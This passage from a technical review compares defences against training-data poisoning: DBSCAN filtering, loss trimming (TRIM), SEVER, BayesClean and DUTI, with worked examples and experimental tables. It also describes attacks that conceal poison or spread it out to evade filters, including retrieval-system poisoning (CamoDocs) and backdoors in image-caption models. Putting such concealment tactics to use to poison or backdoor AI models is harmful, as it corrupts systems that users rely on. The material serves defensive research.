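*CamoDocs* (2026) shows what can happen when the attacker does spread out the planted documents. It attacks retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. These documents are not training data, but the filter must likewise separate good items from planted ones. When the defender used DBSCAN, the attack succeeded between 37% and 39.3% of the time across all the radii tested. DBSCAN either labelled nearly everything as noise (every document, at one of the smaller radii) or formed only loose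 clusters, and neither result triggered the filter's threshold.

Filters that measure a point's influence on the model have a corresponding weakness. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests one on text-summarisation models with 10% of the training data poisoned. The filter found 90.4% of the poison, averaged over nine models and six datasets, but 73.8% when the attacker spread the poison evenly over all levels of influence. The poison it missed would be 2.6% of the original dataset, close to the 3% that did so much damage to Enron and IMDB, although the models and attacks are different. A separate test of the finished model still identified every poisoned model, so the defender would have known that the filter had missed something.

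### How much to discard, and which examples to trust

Recent filters perform best when the poison differs from clean data in some way that does not depend on its loss. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) groups recordings of spoken commands by their sound and discards those whose label differs from the rest of their group. The final version removed over 98% of the backdoor poison in most tests. Adding a step that separates the groups more clearly reduced the share of clean recordings discarded from 7.42% to 5.50%.

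The same approach works on captioned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) scores each captioned image by how unusual its neighborhood in the data is, discards the worst 10%, and trains a new model from scratch. For most of the attacks tested, this reduced the success rate to below 1% and hardly changed performance on clean images. Trimming by loss might have kept this poison. But the paper calls the number of samples to remove "a challenging question", and the 10% was chosen in advance.

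*TraceGuard* (2026) tries to estimate that number from the data. It filters multimodal training sets, such as images with captions, and compares its estimate with a fixed removal of 5% and with a cut-off at the true poisoning rate. The results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack and poisoning rate | Estimated amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, 20% | removes 20.07% of the data and all the poison; attack success falls from 99.2% to 4% | fixed 5%: attack success stays at 97.6% |
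| TokenSwap, 50% | removes half the data and finds 92.13% of the poison | true rate: also removes half, but finds 50.8% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor, 20% | finds 3.38% of the poison; attack success stays at 90.35% | true rate: attack success falls to 0.01% |

The second row shows that a correct z is not enough on its own. The cut-off at the true rate did no better than chance, since discarding half the data at random would also find about 50% of the poison. In the third row, the failure came from the estimate. *TraceGuard* had found all the poison from the same attack at a rate of 10%, so a defender who tested it only at that rate would not have expected it to fail at 20%.

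A small set of verified clean examples may help a defender, but almost none of them can be poisoned. The set could supply the true class centres that the simplest certificate assumes. DUTI, another defence in the review by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, uses such a set to identify the training points that most influence validation error. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five defences that rely on a trusted set, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned, which is at most four examples in 500. *SAGE* instead uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, labelled as such. This makes sense after an incident, when investigators have usually found some of the poison, but a defender who has never seen an attack has no poisoned examples.

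### When density separates the poison

*Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* makes the strongest theoretical case for sanitisation. Ding and colleagues prove that the best subset for an SVM is hard to find, then look for conditions under which DBSCAN separates the poisoned points exactly. Their theorem requires the clean points in a class to be a random sample from one connected region with a smooth boundary. Every poisoned point must be more than a distance δ from that region, and δ must not exceed the radius of the boundary's sharpest curve. There must also be fewer poisoned points than clean ones.

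The proof starts with a sampling theorem. If the clean sample is large enough, then with constant probability every ball of radius δ inside the region contains more than m clean points. The next step is to run DBSCAN with r = δ and MinPts = m. Every clean point is then a core or border point, and because the region is connected, all the clean points join a single cluster. No poisoned point is close enough to a clean point to join that cluster. The clean points therefore form the largest cluster, and all the points outside it are poisoned.

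The necessary sample size depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which measures how many directions the data vary in. Ding and colleagues use the doubling dimension ρ, the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of radius r can cover the data inside any ball of radius 2r. Points spread over a flat sheet in a 1,000-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension close to the sheet's. The theorem requires more data as ρ rises, but the number of features does not appear in the bound.

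For evenly spread data, the larger term in the required sample size grows approximately as

ρ × (Δ/δ)^(2ρ) × (1/ε)^(ρ + 2)

where Δ is the diameter of the region and ε, a tolerance used in the proof, must be below 1/8. If Δ is ten times δ and ρ is 2, this is more than 80 million points even without the constant factors. With ρ = 10 it is about 7 × 10³¹. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably far too conservative, partly because it demands the removal of every poisoned point. It is more useful for showing which conditions help DBSCAN than for telling a defender how much data to collect.

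In the seven-number example, DBSCAN removes the poison only if it is far enough from the clean values, which are 1 apart. With poison at 6, a radius of 1 separates the two 6s from the clean values, and DBSCAN recovers the clean mean, whereas the loss filter stopped at 3.2. With poison at 5, a radius of 1 or more joins all seven points, and any smaller radius leaves the two identical 5s as the only cluster, so no radius keeps the five points that the budget calls for.

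### The experiments with DBSCAN

Ding and colleagues compared DBSCAN with the L2, slab, loss and nearest-neighbour filters and with an SVM that limits the influence of large losses. They repeated each experiment 20 times. For the synthetic data, they drew 10,000 points from two polynomial surfaces and used the degree of the polynomials as a rough indicator of intrinsic dimension. Raising the degree from 25 to 65 sharply reduced the accuracy of most methods and had more effect than raising the number of features. As the share of poison grew, accuracy changed least with DBSCAN.

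They also measured how well each filter identified the poison, using the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of discarded points that were poisoned and the share of poisoned points that were discarded, so a perfect filter scores 1. On the synthetic data, the loss and nearest-neighbour filters both scored below 0.1. Results varied more on three real datasets with 4% to 10% poison. The scores below are for an attack that Koh and colleagues designed to get past filters.

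| Filter | Letter (1,520 points, 16 features) | Mushrooms (8,124 points, 112 features) | Satimage (2,236 points, 36 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| L2 | below 0.1 | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| Slab | below 0.1 | 0.17 to 0.30 | below 0.1 |
| Loss | below 0.1 to 0.19 | below 0.1 to 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.17 | below 0.1 to 0.52 |

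If a filter discards as many points as the attacker inserted, its F1 score equals the share of the poison it removes. Random discards would then score about 0.04 to 0.1 at these poisoning rates, so a score below 0.1 may be no better than guessing. A filter that scores 0.72 would leave more than a quarter of the poison in place. Under a second attack, which flips labels, the L2 filter scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on Satimage and the loss filter reached 0.71. DBSCAN still matched or beat every other filter in every case.

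These tests favour DBSCAN in two ways. Ding and colleagues set its radius using the true number of poisoned points, and they took the attack from work on evading other filters. An attacker who expected DBSCAN could try to place a chain of points that joins the poison to the clean cluster, or spread the poison out as *CamoDocs* does. Ding and colleagues also did not solve the exact n − z problem on any of the datasets, so they compared DBSCAN only with one robust SVM and several filters that need less computation. Their results show that it beats those methods, but not whether it beats the best subset, which is the most relevant competitor.

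### Choosing between a filter and trimming

A filter is the better choice when poison stands out in the features, the clean data form one dense region, and the model takes a lot of compute to train. It is also better when several teams will train different models on the same data, since each model would otherwise need its own trimmed fit. For backdoors, the defender should use a filter designed for them. Filters are less suitable when the data contain small legitimate groups far from the rest. If a class consists of two separate clusters, a filter that keeps only the larger one discards every clean point in the other.

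Trimming suits regression better than cleaning the data first, especially when the poisoned points have ordinary features but false responses. In that case, the main evidence of an attack is the relation between x and y, which the defender can measure only by fitting a model. Trimming is also better when the defender can justify a budget for the number of poisoned points but not an assumption about the distribution of the clean data, because its guarantee doesn't need that assumption. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, even the fast version of trimming had a far lower error than RONI.

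The defender can also filter the data before trimming it. A filter around centres from a trusted source can remove leverage points that would trap alternating minimisation, and the defender can then use trimming to look for false responses among the rest. Trimming still needs the full z, because the defender cannot know whether the discarded points were poisoned.

Suppose a filter removes 60 of 1,200 points, the budget is 200, and all 200 poisoned points get through. Exact trimming then keeps 940 of the remaining 1,140 points, at least 740 of them clean. The factor in the error bound rises only from 1.25 to about 1.27 (940/740), but the bound is now relative to a model fitted to the clean points that the filter kept. If the filter removed an entire group of clean points, the bound does not cover that group.

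## Testing the defence against poison placed close to clean data

A defender can test trimming by adding poison to the training part of a trusted dataset and measuring how well the trained model predicts held-back clean points. The defender knows which points are poison, so they can also count how many the defence removed. The results depend heavily on the attack. In the 2018 tests, TRIM's error was at most 1% above that of a clean model, but in a 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, which placed poison close to the clean data, TRIM often did worse than no defence.

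### Which models to compare

A comparison with the clean model shows how much damage remains, but not whether the defence helped. For that, the defender also needs a model trained on the poisoned data with no defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure the difference as a defence gain:

gain = (error with no defence − error with the defence) / error with no defence

A negative gain means that the defended model is worse than the undefended one. For the running example with z = 2, the mean squared errors on the clean points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are:

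| Poison | Clean model | No defence | Trimming | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two 9s | 2 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| two 5s | 2 | 2.73 | 5.24 | −92% |
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or −50% |

A defence can have a high gain and still leave a bad model. In the 2018 tests on house prices, the attack raised the error of ridge regression about 60-fold, and RANSAC brought it down to 4.66 times the clean error, a gain of 92%. A negative gain can also look worse than it is. If a mild attack raises the error by 10% and the defence has a gain of −20%, the final error is only 32% above the clean one. A test should therefore report both the gain and how the final error compares with the clean error.

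The last row of the table is a run with no poison, which measures how much the defence harms the model when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) includes such a run on 30 synthetic datasets. Its method trims values as it aggregates them instead of discarding training points, but the test is the same. The average error was 0.0948 with no trimming, 0.1007 with a budget of two and 0.1011 with a budget of four, an increase of 6% to 7%. The standard error of each average was about 0.014, more than twice the increase, so the increase would probably have been undetectable if each budget had been tested on different datasets. Using the same 30 datasets for every budget cut the standard error of the difference to 0.0026 for a budget of two and 0.0043 for a budget of four. The increase is therefore fairly clear for a budget of two and uncertain for a budget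 of four.

When the defender trims by loss, the attacker can influence which clean points the defender discards, so an unpoisoned run doesn't capture all the harm of discarding clean data. On the unpoisoned numbers 0 to 4, the software may happen to keep 1, 2 and 3 and lose nothing, but the two poisoned 5s make it discard 0 and 1. In the method that Yang and colleagues use to trim preference data, by contrast, the kept set does not depend on the attack. They divide the error in the training gradient into the bias that the defence causes on clean labels and the effect of the flipped labels it leaves in, and the bias is the same with or without an attack.

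### A test procedure

The defender can organise the test as follows:

1. Vary the true share of poison and the assumed z separately, including a true share of zero and some shares above the budget. If z always equals p, the test never shows what a wrong guess costs.
2. Use attacks with several degrees of concealment, from poison that does as much damage as possible to poison that is hard to tell from clean data.
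3. Count the clean points discarded and the poisoned points kept, both overall and within small groups such as a rare category.
4. In the runs where z = p, compare the trimmed loss of the returned model with the trimmed loss of the clean model.
5. Repeat everything over several random splits of the data, with the same splits for every method.

Step 4 distinguishes a failed search from an unsuitable objective. If the returned model has the higher loss, the algorithm missed a better subset, and more restarts may help. If it has the lower loss, as with the two 5s, a better search would not remove the poison.

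One attack is not enough to compare defences. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) tried 96 settings of a published attack on the Enron spam data, and none defeated all of the simpler defences. They therefore reported the attacks that did the most harm to particular defences, including their own. This is fairer than testing every method on an attack chosen to defeat a competitor.

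They also showed why it matters how many clean points a defence discards. Against their regression attacks, most of the simpler defences did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mostly clean points and so gave the poison more weight.

### Trading damage for concealment

The attacker in the study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues has two objectives, to raise the model's error and to avoid detection. The attacker chooses poisoned points that maximise:

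ω × damage − (1 − ω) × risk of detection

The damage is the model's error on clean validation data. The weight on damage, ω (α in the article), runs from 0 to 1. At ω = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, while at ω = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about concealment. The attack rescales the two objectives so that neither dominates merely because its values are larger.

A poison point's risk of detection depends on its residual under the clean model. For a single point, the risk is lowest about one residual standard deviation from the clean prediction and rises steeply further out. Many clean points also have residuals of about one standard deviation, so a residual of that size gives the defender little reason for suspicion.

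The attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim uses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed the poison against an undefended model and then tested the same poison on every defence. An attacker who knew the victim used trimming could probably do more damage, so the results are not a worst case for TRIM.

They used four public datasets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices in Boston and the energy use of household appliances.

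| Dataset | Training points | Features | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 88 | linear and neural network |
| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 28 | linear and neural network |
| Boston Housing | 253 | 13 | linear |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | linear |

The neural networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. Poisoned points replaced clean training points in batches of about 7.5% of the dataset, up to 45%. The results are averages over ten random splits.

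### Negative gains

Without a defence, the error rose with ω, so poison placed closer to the clean data did less damage. But at ω = 0.1, most of the defences, including TRIM, had a negative gain, meaning a defender would have done better to train on all the data with the poison left in.

Some defences did badly even at ω = 1, where the attacker did not try to hide the poison. They helped only when the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and made the model worse at higher shares. Huber regression performed poorly at every level of concealment on all datasets except Appliances.

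The results for neural networks were similar. Without a defence, the networks had larger errors than the linear models, which suggests that they were easier to poison. On the loan data, the defences also had lower gains than with linear regression. These networks had at most 88 inputs, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

The share of data discarded complicates these findings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a budget to reject 40% of the points, whatever the true share of poison. The error bound for the best subset shows what this implies for trimming:

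| True share of poison | Clean points discarded, at least | Factor in the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1 |
| 15% | 29% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 14% | 2 |
| 37.5% | 4% | 2.67 |
| 45% | 0% | no bound |

When the share of poison is low, discarding so much clean data could by itself produce a negative gain. When the share is 45%, z is smaller than p, so at least a twelfth of the kept set is poison even if the defence ranks every point correctly. The experiment therefore mixes two causes of failure, a wrong budget z and concealed poison.

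Comparing different values of ω at the same poisoned share keeps z constant and so comes closer to isolating the effect of concealment. The comparison is still imperfect because a concealed attack does less damage to the undefended model. This makes the denominator of the gain smaller, so the same loss from discarding clean data looks larger.

How the models were trained may also matter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fitted the linear models with 30 to 70 steps of gradient descent and no penalty on large weights. The version of TRIM they tested therefore used approximate fits, but the proof that TRIM's loss never rises assumes exact fits.

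### Failure with the right count

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM on synthetic data and gave it the exact number of poisoned points, so a wrong budget could not explain its failures. They drew clean points around the line y = 0.8x, with x between −5 and 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. TRIM withstood 20% poison, but from about 24% it began to keep poisoned points.

They think TRIM fails because a large amount of poison pulls the fitted line towards itself. The average error of the clean points then approaches or even exceeds that of the poisoned points, so ranking by residual no longer separates them. Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, uses this to define poisonability as the number of poisoned points at which the two average errors are equal.

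For a mean, the threshold is easy to derive. Let σ² be the variance of the clean points, D the distance of the poison from the clean mean, and q the poisoned share, with all the poison at one value. The fitted mean moves by qD. The squared error of each poisoned point is then (1 − q)²D², and the average squared error of the clean points is σ² + q²D². These are equal when:

q = ½ (1 − σ²/D²)

The threshold is 44% when the poison is three standard deviations away, 28% at 1.5, and 24% at 1.4. So the attacker needs less poison when it is closer to the clean data.

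Trimming can fail even when the share of poison is below this threshold. For the two 5s, D is 3 and σ² is 2, so the threshold is 39%, but even the exact solution fails at a share of 29%. Under the fit to all seven points, each 5 has a squared error of 4.6, well above the clean average of 2.7, but the clean point 0 has an error of 8.2. Trimming discards individual points with large errors, so it can keep poison that fits worse than the average clean point if that poison fits better than a few clean points.

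A defender who sees TRIM fail in a test like this one should apply step 4. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't compare the trimmed losses, so we can't tell from their example whether TRIM missed a better subset or the poison meant the clean subset was no longer the best.

### Two meanings of "inlier"

The 2018 study appears to conflict with these results, because Jagielski and colleagues also describe their poisoned points as inliers. They define an inlier as a point very similar to the true data distribution, and their statistical attack does start from random draws that fit this definition.

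All responses lay between 0 and 1, and the statistical attack set each poisoned response to whichever limit did more damage. Most of the strongest optimisation attacks started from copies of real points whose responses had been moved to the farther limit. If a real point has a response of 0.3 and the clean model predicts 0.3, its poisoned copy has the same features but a response of 1. Its residual is then 0.7, about as large as the permitted range allows.

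An attack that only maximises damage naturally produces poisoned points with large residuals. Jagielski and colleagues find that each step of their optimisation moves a poisoned point's response further from the original regression line, because a more distant point pulls the fitted line harder.

Trimming ranks points by their residuals, so it can find a false response attached to ordinary features. The poison in the 2026 study has small residuals, so this ranking cannot identify it. The 2018 tests are therefore good evidence that TRIM resists false responses near the limits of the range, but they don't show whether it resists poison close to the regression line.

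The two studies also differ in how much data they poisoned and trimmed. Jagielski and colleagues set z equal to p and used at most 20% poison, while the later study fixed z at 40% and used up to 45% poison. Some of the gap between their results would probably remain even if both had used the same attack.

### BayesClean

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, uses Bayesian linear regression, which treats the weights as uncertain and gives each point a predicted response μ and a predictive variance. This variance is the estimated noise in the data plus the uncertainty about the weights at that point's features. With s for its square root, the method works as follows:

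1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, estimating the noise as well as the weights.
2. Accept the points whose responses lie within 0.5s of μ.
3. Flag the points between 0.5s and 1.5s away for inspection, and reject those further out.
4. Train the final model on the remaining points.

Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data increases the estimated noise, which widens the interval. The number of points discarded therefore depends on the data. In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged points, keeping only those within half a standard deviation.

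The article describes step 2 of BayesClean as checking whether a response y lies in an interval around the prediction μ, but the printed rule compares |y| with |μ + 0.5s|. Under that rule, a response of 0 always passes, however far it is from μ. An implementation that matches the description would use |y − μ| ≤ 0.5s.

BayesClean needs no z, but its cut-offs serve much the same purpose. If the residuals of clean data are normally distributed, about 62% of them lie more than half a standard deviation from zero. The version used in the experiments would therefore discard more than half of a clean dataset, compared with the 40% set for the other methods. The discards fall about equally on both sides of the line, which limits the harm, but a run on unpoisoned data is needed to measure the loss.

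The running example shows how the strict cut-off can help or hurt. With a nearly flat prior on the mean, BayesClean keeps only 2 and 3 when the poison is two 5s. Its estimate of 2.5 is closer to the correct value of 2 than trimming's 3.8 or the undefended 2.9. When the poison is two 9s, BayesClean keeps 3 and 4 and returns 3.5, whereas trimming returns 2.

The experimental results partly fit this pattern. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, even if the attacker concealed the poison. Its gain was more stable, and sometimes rose with the amount of poison. In the synthetic example, it still removed the poison at 24% and 30% poisoning, where TRIM did not. At low poisoning rates with ω = 1, it was about as good as the other methods. On the neural networks, it was competitive in most cases, though some of its gains were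 negative.

Between 20% and 40% poison, BayesClean's rivals discarded enough points to remove all the poison, so discarding too few points can't explain BayesClean's lead there. The comparison still favours BayesClean in one respect, because the same researchers designed both it and the attack, although the attacker did not know about any of the defences. An independent test should include an attacker who knows the cut-offs and can place poison just inside them.

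### SEVER and poison that pulls together

SEVER scores points by their gradients, so it can catch poison that a loss filter misses. For a line through the origin, a point's gradient is its x value times its residual, the difference between its predicted and actual response. A point with a moderate residual can therefore have a large gradient if its x value is large.

Suppose the clean points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the attacker adds (10, −3). A line through the origin fitted to all five points has a slope of zero. The poisoned point then has an absolute residual of 3, while the clean point (4, 4) has an absolute residual of 4, so a loss filter with z = 1 discards the clean point. The gradients of the clean points are −1, −4, −9 and −16, while that of the poisoned point is 30, so SEVER discards the poisoned point and the slope returns to 1.

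In tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42 on a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poison, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the simpler defences and 1.23 without poison. On the Enron spam data with 1% poison, SEVER misclassified at most 7.3% of emails, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the simpler defences and 3% without poison.

At 3% poison on the spam data, SEVER's error rose to 13.5% under the worst attack. The first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could not detect them until it had removed other poisoned emails. Using three rounds of removal instead of two reduced the error to at most 7.4%. A defender who tests SEVER should therefore vary the number of rounds as well as the number of points it discards.

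The 2026 study was less favourable to SEVER, which, much like TRIM, did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. This is compatible with the earlier results, which went no higher than 10% poison. SEVER's theoretical guarantee also weakens as the poisoned share ε grows, since its error term is proportional to √ε. The guarantee requires that the gradients of the clean data do not vary too much. For a model that predicts a single number, the gradient is the residual, so SEVER ranks points in the same order as a loss filter and has the same weakness to values like the two 5s.

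### DUTI and a small trusted set

DUTI, the method in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018), assumes that experts have verified a few examples that the attacker can't change. There are too few of these to train a good model. DUTI looks for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the trained model agree with the trusted examples, and flags the points whose responses would have to change as suspect.

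For regression, DUTI chooses a change δᵢ to each response and minimises:

average loss on the trusted examples + average loss on the changed training data + (γ/n) Σ|δᵢ|

The model is always the one ordinary training would produce from the changed data. The last term favours changing few responses. DUTI starts with the largest γ that still produces a change, then halves it repeatedly, so the most suspicious points appear early.

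A single trusted example can be enough to identify the two 5s. If an expert has verified the value 2, and its loss has the same weight as the average training loss, DUTI ranks the seven numbers by their distance from 2, and the 5s come first at a distance of 3. Without the trusted example, the same procedure would rank the numbers by their distance from the poisoned mean of 2.86, and the clean point 0 would come first.

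In the 2026 study, DUTI performed well on three of the four datasets with linear regression, and poorly on Boston Housing. Its trusted sets were about 3% the size of the training sets, which gave it 296 examples for Appliances but only 8 for Boston Housing. That is fewer than Boston Housing's 13 features, so it may have been too few to show which way the poison had moved the model. The other defences had no trusted examples, so these results are a poor guide to how DUTI would compare with them on equal terms.

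DUTI also needs a count. Zhang and colleagues have the expert set an examination budget, which is the number of flagged points the expert is willing to check. Setting it too high wastes the expert's time but need not remove good data, because the expert can clear a point after looking at it. A defence that discards points automatically does so without this review.

Trusted examples also help a defender who prefers trimming. The defender can train one model with trimming and one without, compare their errors on the trusted examples, and deploy the better one. This directly checks for negative gain on the data received, though eight examples would rarely be enough to distinguish two similar models.
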